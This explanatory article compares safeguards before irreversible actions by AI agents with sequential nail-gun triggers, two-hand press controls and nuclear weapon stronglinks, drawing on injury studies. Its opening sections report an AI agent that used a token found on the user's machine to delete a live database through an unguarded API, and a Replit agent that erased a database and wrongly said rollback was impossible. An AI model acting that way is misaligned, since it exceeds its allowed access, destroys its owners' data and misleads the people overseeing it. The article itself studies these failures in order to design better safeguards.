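# Sequential interlocks and two-step activation for irreversible actions by AI agents

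## Irreversible actions and the gates placed before them

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more effort or money than the action took. Examples include firing a nail into a person and deleting the only copy of a company's records. Engineers prevent such accidents with gates, which are conditions that a person, a program or a physical part must meet before an action runs. Power tools have had gates for decades, and AI agents that make payments, delete data or publish content now have similar ones.

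*Nail Gun Safety*, a 2011 guide from the US workplace safety agencies NIOSH and OSHA, describes a carpenter who was waiting with his finger on the trigger of a nail gun when a co-worker, walking backwards and dragging a sheet of plywood, bumped into the gun's nose. The gun drove a nail into the co-worker's back, nicking his kidney, but he recovered. It had a contact-trip trigger, which fires whenever the nose and trigger are both pressed, in either order. A sequential trigger fires only if the nose is pressed before the trigger, so the same bump would not have fired a nail.

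In April 2026, an AI agent used a single command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud host Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) reproduces the command. It carried a valid access token, which was all Railway's system required, and the system included no step for a person. Any gate should therefore be tested for whether it still works when nobody is paying attention.

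### How a request becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment interface. The model itself produces only text, so it acts by writing tool calls, each of which is a request to run a command or use an outside service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for the company's Claude models. A developer first lists the available tools and the format for requests to each. The model then writes a request in that format, giving the tool's name and details such as a file path, or an amount and a payee. Ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write its next request.

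An agent's request always passes through code before the operation runs, and developers can place a gate in that code. An external service can apply another gate later. For example, a bank can hold a payment for review, and a hosting provider can delay a deletion.

But a gate stops only the requests that pass through it. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their databases, held deletions for 48 hours. The agent instead found an access token on the user's machine and sent its command to the API, the channel for commands from other programs, where deletions took effect immediately. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* explain that software running unattended has nobody to prompt, so it has an approval step only if its developer builds one.

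### Degrees of reversibility

In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, restates this yes-or-no test. Recent work on agents distinguishes degrees of reversibility instead. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes. The first contains actions that change nothing. A reversible action has an exact inverse that restores the previous state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. An action is irreversible if compensation is impossible or its cost is prohibitive.

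Reversing an action exactly is harder than an "undo" button suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must already have the power to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The paper's scale has five classes, each with a suggested limit on what an agent may do alone.

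| Class | What undoing the action takes | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| Restorable | Writing back the saved state; all three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
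| Irreversible | No step recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act without explicit permission |

A local file that an agent has edited can be restored as long as a copy of the old version exists, but restoring it can erase changes a colleague has made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this, and the colleague's work was lost in all four versions of their test file. A merge procedure, which compares the versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the procedure changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve. *Revisable by Design* treats a task's reversibility as known before the task begins, which can hold only while nobody else is working on the same material.

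A sent email fails the condition about outsiders because the recipient may have read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class deliberate disclosure as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, puts a mistaken notification in the milder class because a cancellation message can follow it. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of email is meant, since a second message can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo sending a patient's medical record to a stranger.

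How reversible a settled payment is depends almost entirely on the rules around it. *Task-State Governance* counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Where the payee or the bank offers refunds, the payment may be compensable, though Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund offer does not prove that all the consequences are limited. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line driven by a language model, points out that some services may allow an undo only within a deadline, and that a cloud provider may undo an action without refunding the payment for it.

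The worst of these cases is a deletion that also removes the backups needed to restore the data. A deletion through Railway's API spread to the customer's backups, which then looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway could still restore the database because it keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion was therefore hard to recover rather than strictly irreversible, but only because of copies that the customer did not control.

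The same command can also become reversible or irreversible when the system that runs it changes. On April 13, 2026, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume (a virtual disk) through the API and asked for help on the company's forum. Staff replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions from the dashboard. Less than three weeks later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for deletions through the API. Such a period is a delay window, a set time between an accepted request and its final effect during which the owner can cancel. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar dependence on the system in web browsers. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, although they also tested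 Safari with a different method.

All this makes reversibility hard to judge in advance, for people and agents alike. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, reviewed the draft classes of 148 tools, agreed with 75 and put 67 in a more serious class. Agents can also judge an action to be less reversible than it is. In a July 2025 case described in the UT Austin slides, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database and told its user that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. A gate that depends on an action's class will repeat any errors made in classifying it.

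### Interlocks, confirmations and blocks

An interlock is a gate that makes an action impossible until the machine or system meets a stated condition. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the psychologist Donald Norman describes one that most people have used, a cash machine that withholds the money until the customer takes the card. Customers used to leave without their cards. They can still leave without the money, but seldom do, because they came for it. The interlock works without the customer having to remember the card or read anything.

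A confirmation is a gate that requires a person to approve an action before it runs. A common example is the box that appears when somebody closes a document with unsaved changes. The gate accepts any yes, even from a person who has not read the question.

A soft block is a warning that the person who receives it can override. In Norman's example, he wants to transfer $1,000, about a million won, to a bank in Korea, but types the million into the dollar field. A sensible system would compare the amount with his usual transfers and question it, but let him confirm it if he meant it. Unlike the dialog box for unsaved changes, this warning appears only when something looks odd, so he would rarely see it.

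A hard block is a refusal that the person or agent who meets it cannot override. The daily withdrawal limit on a cash machine is an example, because the customer can do nothing at the machine to lift it. An interlock differs in that the customer can satisfy it there, in this case by taking the card.

Agent software often combines these. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" in which a program first refuses any action on a list of forbidden ones, then allows any action on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for confirmation. Huang and Zhou keep the low-risk actions away from the person because people who see too many prompts start to approve by reflex.

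### Slips and mistakes

The value of a confirmation depends on the kind of error behind the action. A slip is an action the person did not intend, such as pressing the wrong key. A mistake is an intended action that rests on a false belief, such as deleting the wrong database because the person thinks it is a test copy. In a 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman built rules for software design around slips. He developed the wider classification of errors with the British psychologist James Reason.

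Norman illustrates the difference with two examples from his own computer use. In the first, he means to type a capital W but presses Command-W, the shortcut for closing a window, instead of Shift-W. A box asks whether he wants to go ahead. He was expecting a letter, so the box surprises him, and he cancels. In the second, he wants to close a window containing temporary notes, but a different window, which holds unsaved writing, is active. The same box appears. Because he expected it, he does not read it, and he loses the writing when he chooses not to save.

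Norman can tell that something has gone wrong when the box appears after a slip, almost without reading it, because he wasn't expecting it. The box is less effective against a mistake because a person who expects it has no reason to check which window it identifies, which is the only useful information in it. Norman admits that his second example is part slip, since he had forgotten which window was active, but he still concludes that warnings are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes". He advises making the object of the action more prominent and, better still, making the action reversible.

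The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume made this kind of mistake. Two volumes were in conflict, the customer meant to delete one of them, and the command had to include the identifier of the volume to delete. The customer would very probably have answered yes to "Are you sure?" A delay window would have left time to discover the mistake. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 was also this kind of mistake, at least from the perspective of the employee who sent it. The confirmation step used the same wording for drills and real alerts, and one employee could both issue and confirm an alert.

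An agent's wrong action usually looks more like a mistake than a slip. In Abdelwahab's account of the Railway deletion, the agent took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. If such an agent is asked whether it is sure, it may answer from the same false belief. Asking its user is better in principle, but the user did not form the plan and may have no particular expectation for the request to violate. The user may therefore never feel the surprise that saved Norman from his slip.

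### What each kind of evidence can show

Injury records document real harm to people at work and can show whether one trigger hurts more people than another. They are incomplete, however, because workers often do not report nail-gun injuries, as NIOSH and OSHA acknowledge. Experiments can change the gate while keeping everything else constant, but their tasks are artificial. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, used invented files and never had two people write to the same file at the same moment. Accident investigations can trace a single failure step by step, but investigators already know the outcome and may stop at the first person they can blame. Norman reviewed a series of electrocutions at a power company in which every committee had found the workers at fault and looked no further.

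Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of 998,481 tool calls from ordinary work. The company's own model judged each call separately, with little information about the systems around the agent. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen but give no rate, and early reports can be wrong about the damage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the PocketOS deletion wiped out months of data, but by Abdelwahab's account Railway later recovered all of it.

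## How machines enforce two steps in order

The nail gun in the plywood accident fired because both of its controls were down, no matter which was pressed first. Engineers have several ways to make a machine require a particular order, and each prevents some accidents but not others. Stamping presses and nuclear weapons have gates based on related ideas.

### Trigger modes on a nail gun

A nail gun has a finger trigger and a movable tip on its nose, which the user pushes against the wood. The gun can fire only when both are pressed. The trigger modes differ in which orders of pressing them fire a nail, and in what the user must release before firing another.

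*Hand-held non-electric power tools* (2017), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the main firing modes for nail guns. In contact actuation, its name for the contact-trip trigger, a carpenter can keep the trigger squeezed and bounce the gun along a board, firing a nail at every touch. In full sequential actuation, the user must press the nose against the wood before squeezing the trigger, and must release both before the gun will fire again. Single sequential actuation requires the same order, but the user has to release only the trigger between nails.

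NIOSH and OSHA describe another type of nail gun trigger, called single actuation. The user can activate the two controls in either order but must release the trigger before firing another nail. Some manufacturers call this "single sequential", so a nail gun with that label may not enforce an order.

Contact actuation with automatic reversion adds a timer. Under the 2017 standard, if the user holds the trigger for a set time without pressing the nose against anything, the gun switches to a sequential mode, neutral or off. ISO's *Hand-held non-electric power tools* (2026), a draft revision, would require the gun to become inoperable at that point and would limit the time to five seconds.

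| Mode | What fires the first nail | What must happen before the next | Fires again if the gun bounces with the trigger down? | Fires if something knocks the nose with the trigger down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact trip | Both controls down, in either order | Nose up and down again | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with automatic reversion | Both controls down, in either order | Nose up and down again before the time runs out | Yes | Only before the time runs out |
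| Single actuation | Both controls down, in either order | Trigger up and down again | No | Yes, one nail |
| Single sequential | Nose, then trigger | Trigger up and down again | No | No |
| Full sequential | Nose, then trigger | Both up, then nose and trigger again | No | No |

Of the causes in the table, bounce interests tool designers most because it can happen to a carpenter who is using the gun normally. A double fire is a second, unintended nail, usually caused by the gun's recoil. Rick Arnold and Mike Guertin, in a passage Fine Homebuilding quotes from one of its earlier issues, explain that the recoil lifts the nose off the work. Then either the back of the gun bounces off nearby framing or the pressure of the user's arm pushes the nose down again.

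Suppose a carpenter presses the nose of a nail gun against a stud and squeezes the trigger. The gun fires, and the recoil lifts the nose while the trigger stays down. The carpenter's arm is still pushing, so the nose meets the wood again, and both controls are down for a second time. A contact-trip gun fires another nail. A gun in either sequential mode does not, because the trigger was already down when the nose touched the wood. A single-actuation gun does not fire either, because the carpenter has not released the trigger since the last nail.

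The second shot can come before the user is able to react and release the trigger, according to a US Consumer Product Safety Commission finding reported by NIOSH and OSHA, so telling carpenters to let go sooner would not prevent double fires. The two agencies add that new workers may be especially prone to double fires because they push hard on the tool to counter the recoil. Automatic reversion does not help either, since the bounce is over long before a timer of several seconds runs out. The timer does disarm a gun that somebody carries across a site with a finger on the trigger, although a bump in the first few seconds can still fire it.

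If a carpenter keeps the nose pressed down and accidentally squeezes the trigger twice, a single sequential nail gun drives a second nail. A full sequential gun does not, because the carpenter must lift the nose before it will fire again. NIOSH and OSHA rate full sequential as the safest of the four trigger types they describe.

Howard, Branche and Earnest (2016), in *The New ANSI Nail Gun Standard is a Lost Opportunity for Safety*, trace the sequential trigger to a 1972 patent application. They consider having to repeat the sequence for each nail the key feature in preventing injuries. Contact triggers cause more than twice as many injuries as sequential triggers, yet the voluntary US standard they criticise does not require sequential triggers for all construction work. Only one of the 44 members of the body that agreed the standard represented labour, and none represented consumers.

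Lowe, Hudock and colleagues (2015) explain in *NIOSH, Nail Guns, and Consensus Standards* that the US standard requires manufacturers to include a sequential trigger in the package, except with guns that feed nails from a coil, some of which take nails longer than 3.5 inches. A builder can therefore comply without installing the safer trigger. Guidelines issued in New Zealand in 2001 went further. They said that construction sites should withdraw a nailer from service if it can drive nails longer than 50 millimetres in any order other than the one a sequential trigger enforces and cannot be converted.

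### Two-hand controls and two-hand trips

A mechanical power press stamps metal parts. Its flywheel turns continuously, and a clutch connects it to a crankshaft that drives a heavy slide down onto the metal and back up. Operators often place each piece under the slide by hand. The current US rule, 29 CFR 1910.217 (eCFR, *Mechanical power presses*), permits several safeguards for that area. One is a pair of buttons, placed well away from the slide, that the operator must press with both hands.

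The protection this gives depends on the clutch. According to OSHA's *Presses » Press Definitions*, a part-revolution clutch can disengage at any point in the stroke, while a full-revolution clutch stays engaged until the crankshaft has made a complete turn.

A press with a part-revolution clutch can have a two-hand control, which the operator must hold throughout the dangerous part of the stroke. OSHA's *Presses » Two-Hand Controls* explains that the slide stops if either hand leaves its button. A press with a full-revolution clutch can have only a two-hand trip. The operator presses both buttons once, after which the buttons cannot stop the stroke. OSHA's *Presses » Two-Hand Trips* therefore warns that the buttons must be far enough away that the operator cannot reach the dies before they close.

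The rule turns this into a calculation. It assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches per second, so for a two-hand control the buttons must be farther from the dies than

distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time.

If the slide takes 0.25 seconds to stop, the distance is 63 × 0.25 = 15.75 inches. An operator who lets go and reaches for the dies at the assumed speed covers that distance just as the slide comes to rest. The rule requires the actual distance to be greater than this.

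For a two-hand trip, the time in the formula is the longest the dies can take to close after the operator presses the buttons. A full-revolution clutch engages only at certain points in the flywheel's turn. If it has one such point and the operator has just missed it, the clutch waits for almost a full turn, and the slide then needs another half turn to come down, so the rule uses the time for one and a half turns. On a press that turns once a second, the required distance is 63 × 1.5 = 94.5 inches, or nearly eight feet, so a press that can't be stopped mid-stroke needs a lot of floor space. Four engaging points would reduce the longest wait to a quarter of a turn and the distance to 47.25 inches.

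European practice uses nearly the same hand speed. *Two-hand controls* (2020), a safety flyer from the International Social Security Association (ISSA), puts it at 1,600 millimetres per second, which gives a distance of 400 millimetres for a quarter-second response. The flyer's formula also adds a distance that can be zero if covers shield the buttons but must exceed 250 millimetres if they do not, so the same press could need more than 650 millimetres.

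Both calculations depend on the operator starting from the buttons, and the US rule includes two provisions to ensure this. The first is the anti-repeat feature, which limits the press to a single stroke until the operator releases all the buttons. Without it, the slide could come down again while the operator was starting to reach for the finished part.

The other provision covers a stroke that stops halfway. If the operator lifts the right hand to straighten a piece of metal and keeps the left hand on its button, the slide stops. Under the rule, the stroke can resume only after every hand control has been released. Otherwise, an elbow or a dropped tool could press the right button and restart the slide while the right hand was still between the dies. The requirement applies to controls made and installed since August 31, 1971, and to older ones where the operator feeds or removes parts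 with a hand in the danger area.

Two-hand controls protect only the people whose hands are on the buttons, not a helper who reaches in from the side. The rule therefore requires a separate pair of buttons for each operator on a shared press, and the slide moves only when all the operators press their buttons.

### Tying down a button

A two-hand control slows the work, and an operator can defeat it by fixing one button in the pressed position, which is called a tie-down. The operator can then run the press with one hand while the other is under the slide.

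The US rule requires "concurrent" use of both hands, a word OSHA has interpreted in two incompatible ways. Shay (1977), who directed OSHA's office of compliance programming, told a press manufacturer that "concurrent" means using both hands and has nothing to do with timing. He wrote that the rule did not require a press to prevent operators from tying down a button, although doing so violated the rule. He added that OSHA might still issue a serious citation if the buttons were within arm's reach of the dies.

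Fifteen years later, OSHA (1992) told an insurance company's engineer that the operator must press both buttons within a small fraction of a second of each other. On that reading, the design of any press that runs with one button tied down breaks the rule.

OSHA's own definitions do not resolve the conflict. OSHA defines "concurrent" as two or more controls in an operated condition at the same time. A tied-down button is always in that condition, which fits Shay's reading. But the anti-repeat feature requires all the controls to be released before another stroke, and a tied-down button is never released. Taken literally, that requirement should stop the press after one stroke, even without a timing rule. It is also unclear which letter prevails. The 1977 letter's web page presents it as OSHA's interpretation, but a listing under OSHA's *Interpretation of the machine guarding requirements*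 (1997) places the letter beneath a notice that it may no longer represent the agency's policy.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002) avoided the ambiguity by using two terms. Actuation is "simultaneous" if both buttons are held down at the same time, no matter how long passed between the presses. It is "synchronous" if the presses began within half a second of each other. In the standard's strictest type of control, only synchronous actuation starts the machine. If an operator ties down the left button and presses the right one five minutes later, the machine does not start, and the operator must release both buttons and try again. ISO (2019) replaced that edition and still covers synchronous actuation and how to prevent people from bypassing the control.

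An operator can stay well within a half-second limit while using only one hand, by pressing the second button with the elbow of the same arm, a knee or a hip. The 2002 standard lists these methods separately and calls for measures against each, so the position and shape of the buttons matter as much as the timing circuit.

### The unique signal in nuclear weapons

A knock or a piece of tape can imitate a simple input, such as pressing a button or pushing in the nose of a nail gun. Designers of nuclear weapons chose an input, called the unique signal, that accidents are very unlikely to imitate. Hoover's *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, a report from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explains that this signal communicates the intent to detonate to a safety device called a stronglink. The signal must have a form that neither normal conditions nor a broad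 range of accidents are likely to reproduce.

A short circuit can have the same effect as an ordinary switch. If voltage alone were enough to arm a weapon, a lightning strike or a damaged cable might supply it. A stronglink instead responds to a particular pattern. Stray energy may be plentiful in a fire or a crash, but it is very unlikely to arrive in the right pattern. The designers therefore do not have to predict every accident, which matters because the abnormal conditions are, as Hoover puts it, "ill-defined".

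Sandia Lab News (2013) compares one missile warhead's firing system to a vault with two doors. Each door is a shutter inside a stronglink, one electrical and the other magnetic, and opens when its stronglink receives a unique signal. The system also has an accelerometer that closes circuits only if the missile launches as it should. The stronglinks guard against an accident that bypasses the accelerometer and mistakenly supplies power.

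Published slides from Sandia National Laboratories name the wider approach after three principles: incompatibility, isolation and inoperability. Incompatibility means that the weapon should respond only to a signal that accidents do not produce, which is why the signal is unique. Isolation keeps energy away from the critical parts until the signal arrives. Inoperability means that those parts should fail predictably in a severe accident, so that any energy that does get through cannot set anything off. These are design principles, not measured failure rates. Because they concern only accidents, a correct signal sent on a wrong order would still open the stronglink.

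### Five properties of a reliable two-step gate

Five properties do most of the work in these machines, though few machines have all of them.

The first is a fixed order, which is useful because accidents tend to produce the two inputs in a particular order. NIOSH and OSHA note that carpenters usually keep a finger on the trigger because a full four-finger grip is the natural way to carry an eight-pound nail gun. The trigger is often down before the nose touches anything. In April 2007, a 26-year-old construction worker in Idaho slipped and fell with his finger on a contact trigger. The nose hit his head and the gun drove a three-inch nail into his skull, killing him. The gun's safety controls were intact. A sequential trigger requires the user to press the nose against a surface before pulling the trigger, which is the opposite of the usual order in a fall or collision. Two-hand controls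 have no fixed order between left and right, but they require the operator to release both buttons before pressing them again.

Requiring the operator to release a control before repeating an action is separate from requiring two steps in a fixed order. A single-actuation trigger has no fixed order and will fire into a co-worker who bumps into it, but it does not double-fire. Presses apply the same principle to restarts after a fault, so a request made before the fault does not carry over. If the air pressure that works the clutch fails, the clutch disengages, and when the pressure returns the press stays still until the operator starts a stroke again.

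Two inputs protect better than one only if they are independent, so that no single event is likely to supply both. Two buttons that one forearm can press together are in effect one button. When two safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and Sandia's slides call for layers with independent causes of failure. The sequential trigger is weak in this respect because the same person, often with the same hand, pushes the nose and squeezes the trigger. It relies on the order of the two actions instead. Hawaii's missile alert system also let one person do both steps.

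The fourth property is a safe state on failure, which means the machine stops if a part breaks. The brake on a press must engage by itself and need outside power to release, so a power cut stops the slide. Where operators put their hands into the danger area and rely on a two-hand control, the US rule also requires that a fault in the control system leave the normal stopping action working and prevent the next stroke until somebody corrects the fault. The press must also have a monitor that checks the brake on every stroke. If wear lengthens a 0.25-second stop to 0.3 seconds, the required distance between the buttons and the danger area grows from 15.75 to 18.9 inches. Buttons mounted 16 inches away are then too close, and the monitor must block the next stroke. A full-revolution press cannot provide the same protection, because its clutch cannot disengage before a stroke ends.

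Finally, a gate must be hard to hold permanently on. Operators can tie down the controls on a press, and removing the spring from a nail gun's nose tip has a similar effect. NIOSH and OSHA warn that removing the spring makes an unintended discharge more likely, and that a modified tool endangers anyone who later picks it up. Automatic reversion gives partial protection, since a trigger held down for too long stops counting. People usually defeat a gate to save time, so the more work a gate adds, the harder it must be to defeat. The US rule also requires two-hand controls to be fixed in position so that only a supervisor or safety engineer can move them, which keeps operators from shortening the safety distance for convenience.

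### Gates that need attention and gates that do not

Tool manufacturers warn users not to carry a nail gun with a finger on the trigger. IEC (2026), an amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electric nailers, requires a dedicated safety label on guns that offer only contact actuation, with or without automatic reversion. These warnings depend on the carpenter reading, remembering and following them. A sequential trigger removes the need to remember, because a knock on the gun's nose will not fire a nail even if the carpenter is already holding the trigger.

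The main difference between a nail gun's sequential trigger and a confirmation prompt is that the prompt depends on the attention of whoever answers it, while the trigger changes the conditions under which the gun can fire. As long as nobody has altered the gun, the trigger protects against accidental firing from knocks and recoil equally well whether the carpenter is tired or alert.

A sequential trigger does not prevent a nail gun from firing at the wrong target, because the nose tip detects only pressure and cannot distinguish a stud from a thigh. NIOSH and OSHA list several injuries that happen with every type of trigger, such as when a nail passes through the lumber into the hand holding it or ricochets off a knot. In those cases the carpenter meant to fire and performed the two steps correctly. A sequential trigger therefore does little to prevent mistakes, though it works well against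 slips.

A two-hand control can protect even an operator who wrongly believes that the press is switched off, because someone reaching into it with both hands cannot also be pressing the buttons. Having both hands on the buttons is closely related to having them clear of the dies, whereas a sequential trigger's condition, that the nose went down first, is only loosely related to whether the nail will hit somebody.

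The choice of condition matters just as much in software. Before an agent deletes a database, a program could check that a recent backup exists somewhere the agent cannot reach, and block the deletion if there isn't one. The check would work without anyone present, and the backup would limit the damage even if the agent had chosen the wrong database.

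## Nail-gun injuries under the two triggers

Nail guns cause about 37,000 emergency room visits a year in the United States, according to NIOSH and OSHA. A sequential trigger should prevent injuries from knocks and recoil, but not others. The best evidence on how many it prevents comes from apprentice carpenters around St. Louis. Unusually, the region has a large unionized homebuilding workforce, and researchers have worked with the carpenters' union there since the late 1990s.

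### The apprentice surveys of 2010–2013

The main results appear in *Musculoskeletal Concerns Do Not Justify Failure to Use Safer Sequential Trigger* (Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson, 2015). Between 2010 and 2013, two experienced carpenters on the research team visited classrooms at two union training schools and asked apprentices to fill in a short anonymous questionnaire. They collected 2,552 surveys, a response rate of 95%. The apprentices reported how many hours they had spent building houses in the past year, how many hours a week they usually used each type of trigger, what training they had received and any injuries.

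The comparison of triggers uses the 743 surveys that gave hours of use for each type. It counts only injuries that happened while the apprentice was using the gun, so that the injuries and the hours are for the same person.

| Group | Hours of use | Injuries | Injuries per 10,000 hours | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact trip | 325,420 | 52 | 1.6 | 1.8 (1.2–2.8) | 1.7 (1.1–2.6) |
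| Sequential | 362,008 | 32 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained | 582,016 | 61 | 1.0 | 0.48 (0.30–0.78) | 0.60 (0.37–0.98) |
| Untrained | 105,412 | 23 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |

The rate ratio, which is the contact-trip rate divided by the sequential rate, is 1.8, so an hour with a contact-trip gun carried 1.8 times the injury risk of an hour with a sequential one. The 95% interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well if chance is the only source of error. Apprentices in their first year with the union had more than twice the injury rate of those with at least two years, so the comparison could be distorted if beginners used one trigger more than the other. The ratio adjusted for training and time in the union is 1.7.

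The absolute difference is about 0.7 injuries per 10,000 hours, or one injury avoided for every 14,000 hours of use. A carpenter who uses a nail gun for 1,000 hours a year could expect an injury about every six years with a contact-trip trigger and about every eleven with a sequential one.

Most of these injuries were minor. Of the 119 apprentices who reported an injury in the past year, 84 sought no medical care and 104 missed no work. These 119 include apprentices who did not say how many hours they had used each trigger.

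The ratio changed little from 2005 to 2008. *Prevention of Traumatic Nail Gun Injuries in Apprentice Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2008) reports adjusted ratios of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 from surveys of the same schools from 2005 to 2007, even though the overall injury rate per hour worked fell by about a third. A further round in 2008, described in *Continued progress in the prevention of nail gun injuries among apprentice carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2010), gave 2.1. That round had only 18 injuries in the trigger comparison, and its interval of 0.77 to 5.5 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The agreement between rounds makes chance an unlikely explanation, but every round used the same schools and method, so a flaw in the method would affect them all.

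### Which injuries remain

In an earlier study, *Nail gun injuries in residential carpentry*, Lipscomb, Dement and colleagues asked injured carpenters about 80 nail-gun injuries from 1999 to 2002. They judged that a sequential trigger would probably have prevented 36 of them, or 68% of those involving contact-trip guns. Ricochets and nails that went through the wood made up similar shares of the injuries under both triggers.

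If a sequential trigger prevented 68% of contact-trip injuries, the rate ratio would be about 3, but the surveys found 1.7 to 2.1. Hindsight may have made the investigators too confident, though the surveys may also understate the benefit, for reasons given below.

The most serious accidents look more preventable than the average one. Lowe, Albers and colleagues (2016), in *Serious Injury and Fatality Investigations Involving Pneumatic Nail Guns, 1985–2012*, read official summaries of 258 cases, most of them from California, which has stricter reporting rules than most states. They judged that the lack of a full sequential trigger contributed to 53.5% of the cases, probably contributed to another 17.2%, and played no part in 19.5%. The rest were unclear. In about half of the cases, the gun fired a single unintended nail when its nose touched somebody's body. Only 30% happened while the user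 was deliberately nailing, and 22% of the victims were not using the gun.

These cases give no injury rate for either trigger, but they show how investigators explained the accidents. The official record allows only one "human factor" per case. Investigators chose misjudgment of a hazardous situation in 94 of 257 cases and the category that includes missing engineering controls in 10. Contractors tend to explain the injuries in a similar way. In Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson's *Perspectives of Residential Contractors on Nail Gun Safety* (2010), 55% attributed nail-gun injuries to careless workers.

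### Training compared with the trigger

If carelessness were the main cause, training might be a better remedy than a new trigger. Training does appear to help, since trained apprentices in the 2010–2013 surveys had an adjusted injury rate 0.60 times that of untrained ones. The equivalent figure for the trigger is 0.59 (1 ÷ 1.7), so the two measures gave almost the same protection per hour.

Apprentices with more training also had fewer injuries. In 2007, those who had received neither school training nor hands-on instruction had 3.7 injuries per 10,000 hours. Those who had received only one had about 2, and those who had received both had 1.3.

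How much each measure could still achieve depends on how many people lack it. Lipscomb and colleagues (2010) estimated this with a standard formula:

share of injuries preventable = p(RR − 1) ÷ [p(RR − 1) + 1]

The share of injuries that removing a risk would prevent is p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)], where p is the share of hours exposed to the risk and RR is the rate ratio. In 2008, apprentices spent 39% of their nailing hours using contact-trip guns, with a rate ratio of 2.1. Replacing those triggers would therefore have prevented 0.43 ÷ 1.43, or 30%, of injuries, compared with 9.2% for training everyone before they got hurt. For 2010–2013, the formula gives about 25% for the trigger and 9% for training. The trigger figure is higher because apprentices in those years worked 47% of their hours with contact-trip guns but only 15% without training. In a workforce with little training, the gap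 would be smaller or might reverse. The formula also assumes that the trigger and the training caused the differences in injury rates.

Lipscomb and colleagues support training for everyone but think it makes more sense to train people on the safer tool. A sequential trigger protects both bystanders and whoever picks up the gun. Co-workers caused six of the 119 injuries in the 2010–2013 surveys, five of them with contact-trip guns, and a victim's own training does little to prevent such injuries. Training is also harder to deliver outside the union, where most US house building takes place and carpenters usually have no formal apprenticeship. NIOSH and OSHA estimate that even trained workers face twice the risk with contact-trip triggers as with sequential ones.

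### The objection that sequential triggers slow the work

Each nail takes longer with a sequential trigger. Lowe, Albers and Hudock (2014), in *A biomechanical assessment of hand/arm force with pneumatic nail gun actuation systems*, timed one experienced carpenter at 1.31 seconds per nail with contact trip and 1.97 with sequential, which is 50% longer. The extra time was spent pressing the nose down and then squeezing the trigger, since moving the gun between nails took the same time with both. They also cite a 1998 study of factory-style nailing in which contact trip was almost twice as fast.

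However, carpenters spend most of their time on tasks other than nailing. In *How much time is safety worth?* (2008), Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues had ten journeymen each build two sheds, one with each trigger. The sequential trigger added an average of 10 minutes, which was 10% of the nailing time but only 0.77% of the 1,298 minutes a shed took to build. The number of nails and the accuracy of their placement did not differ significantly between the triggers. Differences between carpenters affected the time more than the choice of trigger did.

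The sheds were only 8 by 10 feet, and the carpenters had an average of 13 years in the trade, according to CPWR's *Nail Guns*, a summary from a construction safety research center. The experiment also did not compare the triggers separately on flat work such as subfloors, where bouncing the gun along a board saves the most time. But nailing took up only about 7.5% of the job, so even a 50% slowdown in nailing would have added less than 4% to the total time. The increase would be larger for a crew member who only nails. A New Jersey contractor who switched his crews to sequential triggers told NIOSH and OSHA that the change added a few hours per house.

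### The objection that sequential triggers strain the hand

The other objection is that squeezing the trigger for every nail could injure the hand, in particular by causing trigger finger, a painful catching of the tendon. *Pneumatic Nail Guns* (Albers, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to a 1999 Washington State report, which recommended sequential triggers for beginners but suggested that experienced workers could move to contact trip, partly to protect their fingers. The report offered this as an opinion, without injury data comparing the triggers. A manufacturer's lawyers later cited the report in court to defend contact-trip guns, and in 2009 Oregon's safety agency recommended contact trip for rapid flat nailing for similar reasons.

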